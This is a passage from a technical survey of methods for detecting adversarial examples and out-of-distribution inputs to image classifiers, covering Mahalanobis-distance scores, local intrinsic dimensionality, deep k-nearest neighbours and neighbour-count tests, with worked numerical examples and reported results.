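Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the density estimate with one Gaussian distribution per class. Writing f(x) for the output of the layer before the logits, they averaged the outputs of each class's training images to get a class mean μ_c. They then measured how the outputs vary around the means of their own classes, and pooled all classes into one covariance matrix:

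Σ = average over all training images of (f(x) − μ_y)(f(x) − μ_y)ᵀ,

where μ_y is the mean of the image's own class. The score of a new input is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a very negative score is suspicious.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each shift according to how much natural outputs vary in that direction. Suppose a layer has two units that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.01. A shift of 0.5 from the class mean in the unit with variance 0.01 gives a squared distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25, while a shift of 2 in the other unit gives 2²/4 = 1. The squared Euclidean distances are 0.25 and 4, so Euclidean distance ranks the two shifts in the opposite order.

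Estimating one covariance matrix shared by all classes takes less data than estimating one per class. For a layer with 512 units, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images for estimating a shared matrix, but only 5,000 per class for estimating ten separate ones.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first adjusts the input before scoring it:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇M(x)).

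This is the fast gradient sign step, except that it moves the image closer to its nearest class instead of away from the correct one. Here ε is the size of the adjustment, not the attacker's budget. The step is useful if it reduces the distance to the nearest class more for natural images than for abnormal ones.

The second refinement combines scores from several layers. Lee and colleagues averaged each feature map to a single number and computed a score M_ℓ at the end of each block of the network. The final score is Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ, with the weights α_ℓ set by logistic regression on labelled examples. A layer that does not help should get a weight near zero.

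Both refinements helped considerably in a test on out-of-distribution images. The test used a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how many SVHN house numbers each score rejected while accepting 95% of natural CIFAR-10 images. The plain score rejected 54.5%. The input adjustment alone raised this to 92.3%, combining layers alone raised it to 91.5%, and using both raised it to 96.4%.

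The class means and the covariance come from natural data alone, but the logistic regression that sets the layer weights needs adversarial examples to learn to detect attacks. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes a version of the score that still gets its weights from images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, which stand in for out-of-distribution data.

Each layer's score is based on the nearest class in that layer, and summing the scores also discards which class that was. An altered image of a cat could be close to the cats in an early layer and close to the dogs in a late one, and still get a good score in both.

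### What a softmax implies about the classes

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model with a connection to the softmax. If class c has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, the logarithm of its density at f is, up to a constant,

−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class because all classes share Σ, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides one class's density by the sum over all classes. This leaves a softmax with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and constant −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c for class c, where β_c is the share of inputs in that class. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead exactly to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues concluded that the hidden-layer outputs of a trained softmax network "might" follow such Gaussians.

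The converse does not hold, because a softmax can give the correct class probabilities even when the classes are not Gaussian. Suppose a hidden unit can output only 1, 0 or −1, with probabilities 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 in class A and 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45 in class B. If the classes are equally common, the odds of A are 9 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. The natural logarithm of these odds is about 2.2 times the output, a linear relation that a softmax can represent exactly, but neither class is close to Gaussian. A softmax fixes only the ratios between class densities. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of f leaves those ratios unchanged and can give the densities almost any shape.

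So the case for Gaussian classes rests on evidence. Lee and colleagues replaced the softmax with a rule that picks the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and compared the accuracies:

| Network and data | Softmax | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.61% | 94.13% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.08% | 77.86% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.62% | 96.58% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.16% | 94.76% |
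| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.64% | 74.01% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.42% | 96.32% |

Accuracy dropped noticeably only for DenseNet, another deep image classifier, on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the rule lowered accuracy by about two percentage points with a 101-layer ResNet and by about five with an 18-layer one.

These results show that the class means and the shared covariance place the boundaries between classes well. A detector needs the shape of each class, which they describe much less accurately. Suppose that in the earlier layer, with variances of 4 and 0.01, class A's mean is at (0, 0) and class B's is at (6, 0). An input at (2, 0.5) has a squared distance of 1 + 25 = 26 from A and 4 + 25 = 29 from B. The 25 appears in both sums, so it doesn't affect the classification, but it makes up almost all of the detection score.

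The same thing happens in higher dimensions. With ten classes and a shared covariance, the comparison between classes uses at most nine directions of the hidden layer. In a layer of 512 units, the Gaussian model could be badly wrong in the other 503 directions without reducing accuracy.

### Results by attack

Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on adversarial examples with the same two kinds of network and three datasets. They trained each detector's weights on 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. These training sets included natural, noisy and adversarial images.

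They compared their score with two others. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the distances to an input's nearest neighbours grow. The other combines kernel density with the softmax confidence, which is a simplified version of Feinman and colleagues' detector without the dropout score. The AUCs for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Density and confidence | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, tuned on fast gradient sign only |
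|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.812 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Basic iterative | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

DeepFool looks for the nearest adversarial example by using geometric formulas for the decision boundary. Its examples were the hardest for the Mahalanobis score to detect, even though their largest change to any input value averaged 0.36, the most of the four attacks. The average for Carlini–Wagner was 0.08.

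Lee and colleagues' introduction probably presents an AUC as a detection rate for Carlini–Wagner examples. They write there that, with a threshold that accepts 95% of natural CIFAR-10 images, their score detected 95.8% of these examples, compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality. In their results section, they give 95.8% and 82.2% for the same comparison, but as AUCs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) repeated the experiment in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* and also reported an AUC, of 0.959.

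If the scores of both groups had normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.958 would catch about 79% of adversarial examples at a 5% false positive rate. That would still be a good detector, but it would miss about one adversarial example in five, compared with one in 24 for a detection rate of 95.8%.

The last column of the table shows how well the score transfers to attacks that the detector has not seen. Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on fast gradient sign examples and tested it on the other three attacks. On the ResNet, the AUC barely fell for the basic iterative method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it fell from 0.916 to 0.781 for DeepFool. On SVHN, the drop for DeepFool was larger, from 0.957 to 0.722, while the older combination of density and confidence reached 0.843. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the AUC did not fall for either DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner.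 The score transfers well in most of these tests, but weights tuned on one attack can still be poorly suited to another.

The detector based on density and confidence transferred much worse. After tuning on the fast gradient sign method, it had an AUC of 0.162 for the basic iterative method on the ResNet and 0.031 on DenseNet. AUCs this far below 0.5 mean that it usually scored adversarial examples as more natural than natural images. This is probably due to the reversal that Feinman and colleagues saw in their dropout scores. A one-step attack tends to leave the network with low confidence, while repeated steps give it very high confidence in the wrong class.

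Lee and colleagues also tried to fool their own detector by generating images that minimise the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The network assigned these images to that class, but the detector still separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs better than the other methods did. However, the images look like random noise, and they did not have to stay close to a natural photograph. An attack that keeps both the perturbation and the Mahalanobis distance small would be a harder test.

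### Low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi thought it implausible that the classes share a covariance matrix, and wanted to know why the score worked anyway. A softmax compares hidden-layer outputs with its weights mainly by angle, so the classes tend to spread outwards from the origin in different directions. Classes that spread in different directions cannot have the same covariance matrix.

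They rewrote the squared distance in terms of principal components, which are the independent directions of variation in the data:

distance² = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the input's displacement along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the training data in that direction. They then split the 512 components of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into the nine with the most variance, which account for about 70% of it, and the remaining 503.

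The two groups turned out to do different jobs. A logistic regression on the first nine components classified CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while the other 503 components alone gave 20.5%. For detecting SVHN images, the order was reversed. The distance over the low-variance components had an AUC of 0.941, slightly above the 0.939 of the full distance, and the distance over the first nine had 0.881. (For the classification test they did not subtract the class means before finding the components, so the two splits are not exactly the same.)

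They also tested a "marginal" score that ignores the classes. It fits a single Gaussian to all the training data and measures the distance from its mean. Across the two networks, three datasets and four attacks, its AUC was within 0.03 of the original score's in 23 of 24 cases when the detector had been trained on the attack. The exception was DeepFool with a ResNet on CIFAR-100, where the AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.735. Class information can therefore matter, but the score usually measures distance from the training data as a whole, in directions where those data hardly vary. *TrustMix* (2026) uses this class-free form for out-of-distribution data.

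This fits Tanay and Griffin's geometric argument that a decision boundary can tilt along directions in which natural data do not vary. It also helps explain why the score needs many such directions. If the 512 outputs were Gaussian, the squared distance of a natural input from its class mean would average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A single displacement that added 25 to the squared distance, like the one in the two-dimensional example, would give an AUC of only about 0.7. If the adversarial outputs instead had a 10% larger standard deviation in every direction, the squared distance would rise by about 108 and the AUC would be 0.98. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that fast gradient sign examples were more spread out than natural data even in the components with the least variance.

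Dividing by small variances also makes the score fragile. If a hidden unit outputs 0 for every training image, its variance is zero. The covariance matrix is then singular (it has no inverse), and the distance is undefined unless one drops that direction or adds a small constant to the variances. A variance close to zero is nearly as much of a problem, because a small error in estimating it can change the distance a lot. If the true variance along the narrow axis is 0.01 but the estimate is 0.005, a shift of 0.5 gives a squared distance of 50 instead of 25. Small errors in the covariance therefore distort the score most in the directions that contribute most to detection, and how best to estimate the covariance remains an open problem.

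### Correcting the Gaussian assumption

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian assumption directly on large ImageNet classifiers. They used the fact that, in high dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian vector is nearly always close to the sum of its variances plus the squared length of its mean. For 1,024 independent Gaussian outputs with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every vector would have a length between 30 and 34.

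The real outputs of SwinV2-B, a network with 1,024 units in that layer, varied far more in length than a Gaussian model predicts, both within classes and between them. Their distribution also had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, so extreme values were more common. The shared covariance did not fit well either. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared one, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, while a vision transformer trained with a particular recipe of data augmentation and regularisation scored 0.05, and its output lengths roughly matched the Gaussian prediction. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how the network was trained.

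Because of this poor fit, the Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B largely followed the length of the hidden-layer output, so the detector treated images with short outputs as natural, whatever they showed. Müller and Hein suggest that this is why it often fails on seemingly easy cases such as a plain black image. An attack that happened to shorten the output might also evade detection.

They correct this by dividing every output by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. This removes the differences in length that Kamoi and Kobayashi had objected to, so the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). The change reduced SwinV2-B's deviation score from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the distribution of its outputs closer to a Gaussian.

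The correction also improved detection. When Müller and Hein set the threshold to accept 95% of natural images, the share of out-of-distribution images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 networks and five out-of-distribution datasets. Only three networks did worse, and two of them came from the training recipe that already gave well-behaved lengths. On SwinV2-B, the wrongly rejected natural images were also spread across more of the 1,000 classes, 728 after the correction compared with 634 before it.

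None of these tests used adversarial examples, so how much the correction helps against attacks is unknown. The correction also discards the length, which would hurt detection if an attack mainly changed the length. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the same method, also for out-of-distribution data, and adds the variance of an input's distances to each class. A natural image should be close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances should vary widely.

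The uncorrected distance can also be smaller for altered inputs than for unaltered ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied it to recordings of electrical activity in the brain, using class means and a shared covariance from the last layer before the classifier. The distance detected resampled recordings and recordings with shuffled channels better than methods based on the network's predictions. It did worse than chance on recordings that had passed through a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves, because these tended to lie closer to the class means than the unaltered recordings did.

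## Neighbours of a hidden-layer output

The Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score can fit real hidden-layer outputs badly. A detector can avoid assuming any shape for the distribution by using only the training images whose outputs lie closest to the new input's. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of these neighbours grows with distance, without using their class labels. Other methods use the labels, and use the distances only to find the neighbours.

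### How fast neighbours accumulate

When points are spread evenly, doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet quadruples the number of points inside it, and doubling the radius of a ball in a solid block multiplies the number by eight. The growth rate depends on the dimension, so if the count rises from N₁ to N₂ as the radius grows from r₁ to r₂, the dimension is ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁). For example, if the count goes from 10 to 40 when the radius doubles, the dimension is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

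Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, applied this idea to hidden layers. Let F(r) be the probability that a random natural input's output lies within distance r of the output in question. The local intrinsic dimensionality at distance r is

LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r),

and the local intrinsic dimensionality itself is the limit of this as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) grows as rᵐ, the formula gives m at every distance.

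Nobody knows F, so they estimated it from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

estimate = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of m that makes the observed distances most probable if F grows as a power of r out to r_k. For distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.693, −0.357, −0.105 and 0. They average −0.289, so the estimate is about 3.5. For distances of 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the average is −0.044 and the estimate is about 22.6. The second estimate is higher because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. The standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, or 22% with 20 neighbours.

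The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged but would sharply lower a kernel density. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with two points that each have 50 neighbours nearby. The two points have the same mean neighbour distance and the same kernel density, but their estimates are 1.53 and 4.36.

They expected adversarial examples to have higher values than natural images. A natural image's neighbours lie mostly on one low-dimensional surface. Once an attack pushes the image off that surface, its neighbours come from several surfaces that together span more dimensions.

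A simpler effect would raise the estimate too. Suppose the input with neighbours at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 moves a distance of 1 at right angles to the surface they lie on. The distances become 1.12, 1.22, 1.35 and 1.41, and the estimate rises from 3.5 to 9.3, although the neighbours are the same four points on the same surface. A high estimate can therefore mean only that the input has moved away from the data. (Strictly, the dimensionality of such an input is undefined, because F is zero at very small distances and the formula divides by it.)

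### Results with local intrinsic dimensionality

To save computation, Ma and colleagues looked for neighbours in random batches of 100 natural images instead of the whole training set, with k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN. They computed one estimate per layer, 26 for the CIFAR-10 network, and trained a logistic regression on these estimates. Images with random noise of the same size as the attack counted as non-adversarial, as in Feinman and colleagues' experiments. They discarded images that the network misclassified without any attack, so they did not test the detector on ordinary mistakes.

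The last column of this table of AUCs gives the older combination of kernel density and dropout uncertainty for comparison:

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, density and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.824 | 0.704 |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the boundary | 0.996 | 0.876 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Basic iterative, continued past it | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
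| Saliency-map attack | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.889 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.938 |

A detector trained only on examples from the fast gradient method still detected Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.933. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

But the numbers vary a lot between studies. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the same statistic did much better against the fast gradient sign method than against Carlini–Wagner, the reverse of Ma and colleagues' result.

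On CIFAR-10, the separation was clearest at the softmax layer, and the reason may have little to do with dimension. A batch of 100 images from ten classes has about ten per class, so 20 neighbours cannot all come from one class. Suppose the network gives every natural image a score of almost exactly 1 for its class. A natural dog has ten neighbours at a distance of about 0.001 and ten at about 1.41, which gives an estimate of 0.28. An adversarial example that has just reached the boundary, with scores of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, is about 0.71 away from every cat and every dog, and these twenty nearly equal distances give an estimate in the hundreds or higher. If the attack continues until the dog score is almost 1, the example's distances match those of a natural dog and the estimate falls back to 0.28.

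In this made-up case, the statistic detects near-ties. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found a similar dependence on confidence in experiments. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 at five values of the confidence parameter κ. They trained one detector for each value of κ, and another on all five values together:

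| κ | AUC, trained on this κ | Detected | AUC, trained on all five | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.842 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 0.832 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 0.822 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 0.820 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 0.821 | 42% |

Training and testing on the same attack at the same κ is about as favourable as conditions get for a detector, and it still missed more than half of the examples from κ = 20 upwards. Training on all five levels made it worse at κ = 0 and did not help at the others. That is what one would expect if low-confidence and high-confidence examples differ from natural images in different ways, since a logistic regression can only draw one boundary. (Lu and colleagues do not give the false positive rates that go with these detection rates.)

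Detection depends on more than confidence. The basic iterative method also produces high-confidence examples when it continues past the boundary, yet Ma and colleagues detected nearly all of them. It runs for 50 steps, while the Carlini–Wagner attack settles at a lead of about κ, so probably only the first attack leaves outputs more extreme than natural ones. Lu and colleagues also tried an elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At κ = 0, the detector's AUC against this attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.822 or 0.939, depending only on the rule for choosing the final example.

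Their results on adversarial examples made on a different network are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of the Carlini–Wagner examples at κ = 0, but the target network classified 96% of those images correctly, so most of them were not adversarial for that network. The MNIST result is better evidence that the detector misses transferred examples. At κ = 40, the elastic-net examples reduced the target network's accuracy to about 2%, and the detector caught only 31% of them.

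In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in the density-and-dropout detector and the Mahalanobis score when attacks had mixed confidence levels. They suggest that earlier descriptions of adversarial examples may hold only near the decision boundary.

Ma and colleagues tested their detector against an attack designed to evade it, which added the dimensionality estimate to the quantity it minimised. The attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images. Adversarial examples that evade the detector could still exist, because the attack may have failed to find them. The estimate is hard to minimise, since an input's neighbours change as it moves. Lu and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues got past the same detector with higher-confidence adversarial examples.

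### Dimension and vulnerability

There is also a theoretical link between dimensionality and attacks, which Ma and colleagues cite in support. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, studied how far an attacker must move a point to change its place in a ranking of nearest neighbours. Suppose a data point is the k_x-th nearest neighbour of some query and the attacker wants it to become the k_t-th nearest. If the number of points within distance r grows as r^ℓ, where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimensionality, the two distances have a ratio of (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ). The attacker must therefore cover a share of about

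1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ)

of the distance to the query. Turning the hundredth neighbour into the nearest takes about 60% of the distance when ℓ = 5 but only 9% when ℓ = 50.

The formula gives only a typical value. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, showed that with a very large dataset the required share is random and distributed as 1 − B^(1/ℓ), where B follows a beta distribution with parameters k_t and k_x − k_t. For k_x = 4, k_t = 2 and ℓ = 10, the formula gives 6.7%. A move of that size succeeds only half the time, and a 10% move succeeds 72% of the time. This contradicts Amsaleg and colleagues' theorem that any move above the threshold always succeeds. Furon's distribution closely matched measurements on six large datasets. In the hidden-layer outputs of CIFAR and ImageNet images, ℓ was often above 30, so small moves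 should often rearrange the neighbours.

According to the theory, an attacker needs a smaller push where natural data already have many local dimensions. This doesn't imply that adversarial examples have a higher dimensionality. Ma and colleagues claim that the estimated dimensionality goes up after the push, but either claim could be true without the other.

The theory also concerns rankings of neighbours, which deep classifiers don't usually use. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that two-layer networks become more vulnerable to off-manifold attacks because natural data have a lower intrinsic dimension than the space around them. Raising the intrinsic dimension while keeping the number of pixels fixed would narrow that gap, so the two theories can give opposite predictions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input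 Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, say that researchers rarely check the assumptions behind such high-dimensional explanations against data.

### The classes of the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018) used the neighbours' labels in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. In each layer, their method finds the 75 training images whose outputs are most similar to the new input's. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours with a different label and adds up these counts over the layers. They call this total the label's nonconformity.

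To judge whether a total is high, the method compares it with the totals for a calibration set of 750 or more labelled images that the network did not train on. The p-value of a label is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity for their true label is at least as high. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, and this p-value is the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose there are three layers and five neighbours in each. An altered image of a cat has 4 cats and 1 dog as neighbours in the first layer, 3 cats and 2 dogs in the second, and 5 dogs in the third. The nonconformity of "dog" is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7, and that of "cat" is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. If ten calibration images have scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, the p-value is 0.1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The method predicts "dog", but with a credibility of only 0.1.

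The method's accuracy on natural images was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's own. On adversarial examples, the accuracy changed as follows, from the plain network to deep k-nearest neighbours:

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| Basic iterative | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
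| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

Papernot and McDaniel attribute the recovered accuracy to the early layers, where many adversarial examples still have neighbours from their original class. Accuracy rose most on the Carlini–Wagner examples, but these were made at κ = 0, the setting that also made local intrinsic dimensionality look more effective than it is. Most adversarial examples that the method still misclassified had low credibility.

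Inputs that are not attacks can also get low credibility, because the score measures how well the training data support a prediction. For a network trained on digits, average credibility was 6% on pictures of letters and 9% on digits rotated by 45 degrees.

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the method itself by altering images so that their first-layer outputs resembled those of images from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. They argue that the successful images are ambiguous or really look like the wrong digit, in which case they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

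### A test on class counts

Counting the neighbours with the "wrong" label treats all wrong labels alike. If natural cats often have dogs as neighbours but almost never trucks, three trucks are more suspicious than three dogs. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) built a test that uses the number of neighbours from each class. It tests whether these classes occur in the proportions that are normal for natural inputs. It does not test the variance of the hidden output, despite the wording in the conclusion of Li and colleagues' review.

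They first model those proportions. Among natural images that the network labels "dog", each of the k neighbours in a given layer belongs to class i with probability πᵢ, and the class counts k₁, …, k_m follow a multinomial distribution with these probabilities. They estimate the probabilities from labelled natural images outside the network's training set, and add a small constant to every count so that no probability is zero.

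A likelihood-ratio statistic then measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones:

T = Σ kᵢ ln( kᵢ / (k πᵢ) ).

T is zero when every count equals its expected value and grows as the counts move away from it. T is computed once against images that the network gives the same label as the new input. It is also computed against the natural images of each true class, because an adversarial example started out as a natural image from one of those classes.

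Suppose there are three classes, three layers and ten neighbours per layer. In every reference group, 80% of the neighbours belong to the group's own class and 10% to each of the others. The network labels an altered cat "dog":

| Layer | Cats, dogs, horses | T, labelled "dog" | T, true cats | T, true horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 7, 2, 1 | 10.85 | 0.45 | 12.93 |
| Middle | 6, 3, 1 | 7.81 | 1.57 | 11.97 |
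| Late | 2, 7, 1 | 0.45 | 10.85 | 12.93 |

In the middle layer, for instance, images labelled "dog" would have 1 cat, 8 dogs and 1 horse on average. The statistic is 6 ln(6/1) + 3 ln(3/8) + 1 ln(1/1) = 10.75 − 2.94 + 0 = 7.81.

The next step turns each statistic into a p-value, the share of natural images in the reference group with a statistic at least as large. A textbook formula exists for this, but it assumes that the neighbours are independent draws with the same probabilities for every image. Some natural dogs sit in mixed neighbourhoods and others don't, so real counts vary more than that, and Raghuram and colleagues use the observed shares instead. Suppose these are:

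| Layer | Labelled "dog" | True cats | True horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Middle | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Late | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.000014 | 0.00042 | 0.000000001 |

To get the final score, the detector divides the largest product among the classes the network did not predict by the product for the predicted label, then takes the logarithm. Here the score is ln(0.00042 / 0.000014) = 3.4, which is high because the image looks more like a typical cat than like a typical image labelled "dog". A natural dog might have products of 0.336 for "dog" and 0.000000002 for "cat", giving a score of −18.9. If the attack also moved the middle layer's counts to 2 cats, 7 dogs and 1 horse, the altered cat's score would fall to −5.9, and whether the detector caught it would depend on the threshold.

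Natural images that the network misclassifies could also score high. Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 95.45% accurate, so mistakes make up only about one in 22 of the images with a given label. If the network labels a cat "dog" and most of the image's neighbours are cats, its p-value among images labelled "dog" will probably be below 0.05, and the test will treat it much like an attack. Raghuram and colleagues instead expect a misclassified natural image to get a medium score, because it is still typical of the natural images with its label.

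### Combining p-values across layers

Fisher's method combines p-values through their product. If n p-values are independent and the input is natural, −2 Σ ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.05 then combine to 0.006, because a natural input is less likely to produce three independent values that low than one.

P-values from successive layers are not independent. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so two images that are close in one layer are often close in the next. A natural image of a cat that looks like a dog will therefore have unusual neighbours in several layers at once. If three layers always gave the same p-value, three values of 0.05 would provide no more evidence than one, so the correct combined value would be 0.05, not the 0.006 obtained by assuming independence.

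Dependence between layers leaves the average of the sum unchanged but increases its spread. With eight layers, −2 Σ ln p averages 16 for natural inputs. Its standard deviation is 5.7 if the layers are independent and 16 if they are identical. A threshold of 32 would flag 1% of natural inputs if the layers were independent, but 13.5% if they were identical.

Raghuram and colleagues avoid this error by using the product of the p-values only as a score and setting the threshold from the share of natural images that exceed it. Dependence between layers can still distort the score, which counts the same information once for every layer that repeats it. Suppose an early layer gives p-values of 0.002 for "dog" and 0.70 for "cat", and a late layer gives the reverse. The two cancel and the score is 0. If the network instead has five late layers that all give those reversed p-values, the score drops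 to −23.4, which hides the early layer's disagreement.

They tried three ways of accounting for the relations between layers. One adds a p-value for every pair of layers, which is the share of natural images whose statistics are at least as large in both. This can catch an input whose statistics are only mildly unusual in each layer but are rarely that large in both at once. The added p-values reuse the single-layer statistics. The CIFAR-10 network has eight layer outputs and 28 pairs, so each reference group gives 36 p-values from only eight statistics.

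Another approach replaces the product of the p-values with their harmonic mean, which tolerates dependence better. The harmonic mean of three p-values of 0.05 is 0.05, so repeating the same evidence does not lower the combined value. The smallest p-value dominates the result. For example, 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.003, whereas Fisher's method gives 0.011.

The remaining option treats the statistics from all layers as one vector. It measures how far the vector lies from its neighbours among the vectors of natural images and computes a single p-value from that distance.

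### Results and the defence-aware attack

Raghuram and colleagues report average precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, averaged as the threshold loosens. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 1/255 and Carlini–Wagner (CW) at κ = 0:

| Version | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, layers and pairs | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |
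| Product, layers only | 0.739 | 0.963 | 0.773 | 0.967 |
| Harmonic mean, layers and pairs | 0.730 | 0.961 | 0.761 | 0.965 |
| One p-value for the whole vector | 0.716 | 0.956 | 0.744 | 0.965 |
| Product, last layer only | 0.635 | 0.914 | 0.740 | 0.966 |
| Product, predicted label only | 0.708 | 0.952 | 0.749 | 0.962 |

The plain product did best, even though it assumes independence, and adding pairs of layers did not help. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that the p-value for the whole vector does worse because there are too few natural images per class. Earlier layers helped on SVHN, but for Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 the last layer alone did as well as all eight. Comparing the input with candidate true classes helped slightly in every case.

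The test outperformed deep k-nearest neighbours, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis score in almost all of the main comparisons on these two datasets, even though, unlike the last two, it needs no adversarial examples for training. Local intrinsic dimensionality did poorly in nearly all of them. Raghuram and colleagues chose the smallest perturbations to make detection hard, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that κ = 0 may be the easier setting for some statistics. In a further experiment with κ between 0 and 22, the test came first on SVHN but lost on CIFAR-10 to a method by Roth and colleagues that measures how the logits respond to noise.

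They also designed an attack on detectors that use neighbours. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + λ ln(neighbours from the true class) − λ ln(neighbours from the target class),

with both counts added up over all layers. An exact count changes in jumps, which gives the attack no gradient to follow, so a Gaussian kernel replaces it with a smooth one. The attacker knows the network but may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses.

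Against this attack, the test no longer had a clear lead. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score did slightly better than the whole-vector version at false positive rates below 20%. On SVHN, Roth and colleagues' method did better as the perturbations grew. On MNIST, the product version, which the attack targets, got much worse with larger perturbations, while the whole-vector version beat all the other methods.

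The attack is probably weaker than it could be. It counts as successful if it changes the predicted class, even if the detector flags the result, and the search settles on the smallest λ that achieves this. The attack also pools the counts over layers, so it can replace neighbours in the layers where that is easiest and leave others almost unchanged, whereas the detector checks each layer separately. Raghuram and colleagues describe a variant that sums the logarithms layer by layer, which would make the attack focus more on layers that still have few neighbours from the target class.

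## How the difference changes from layer to layer and under added noise

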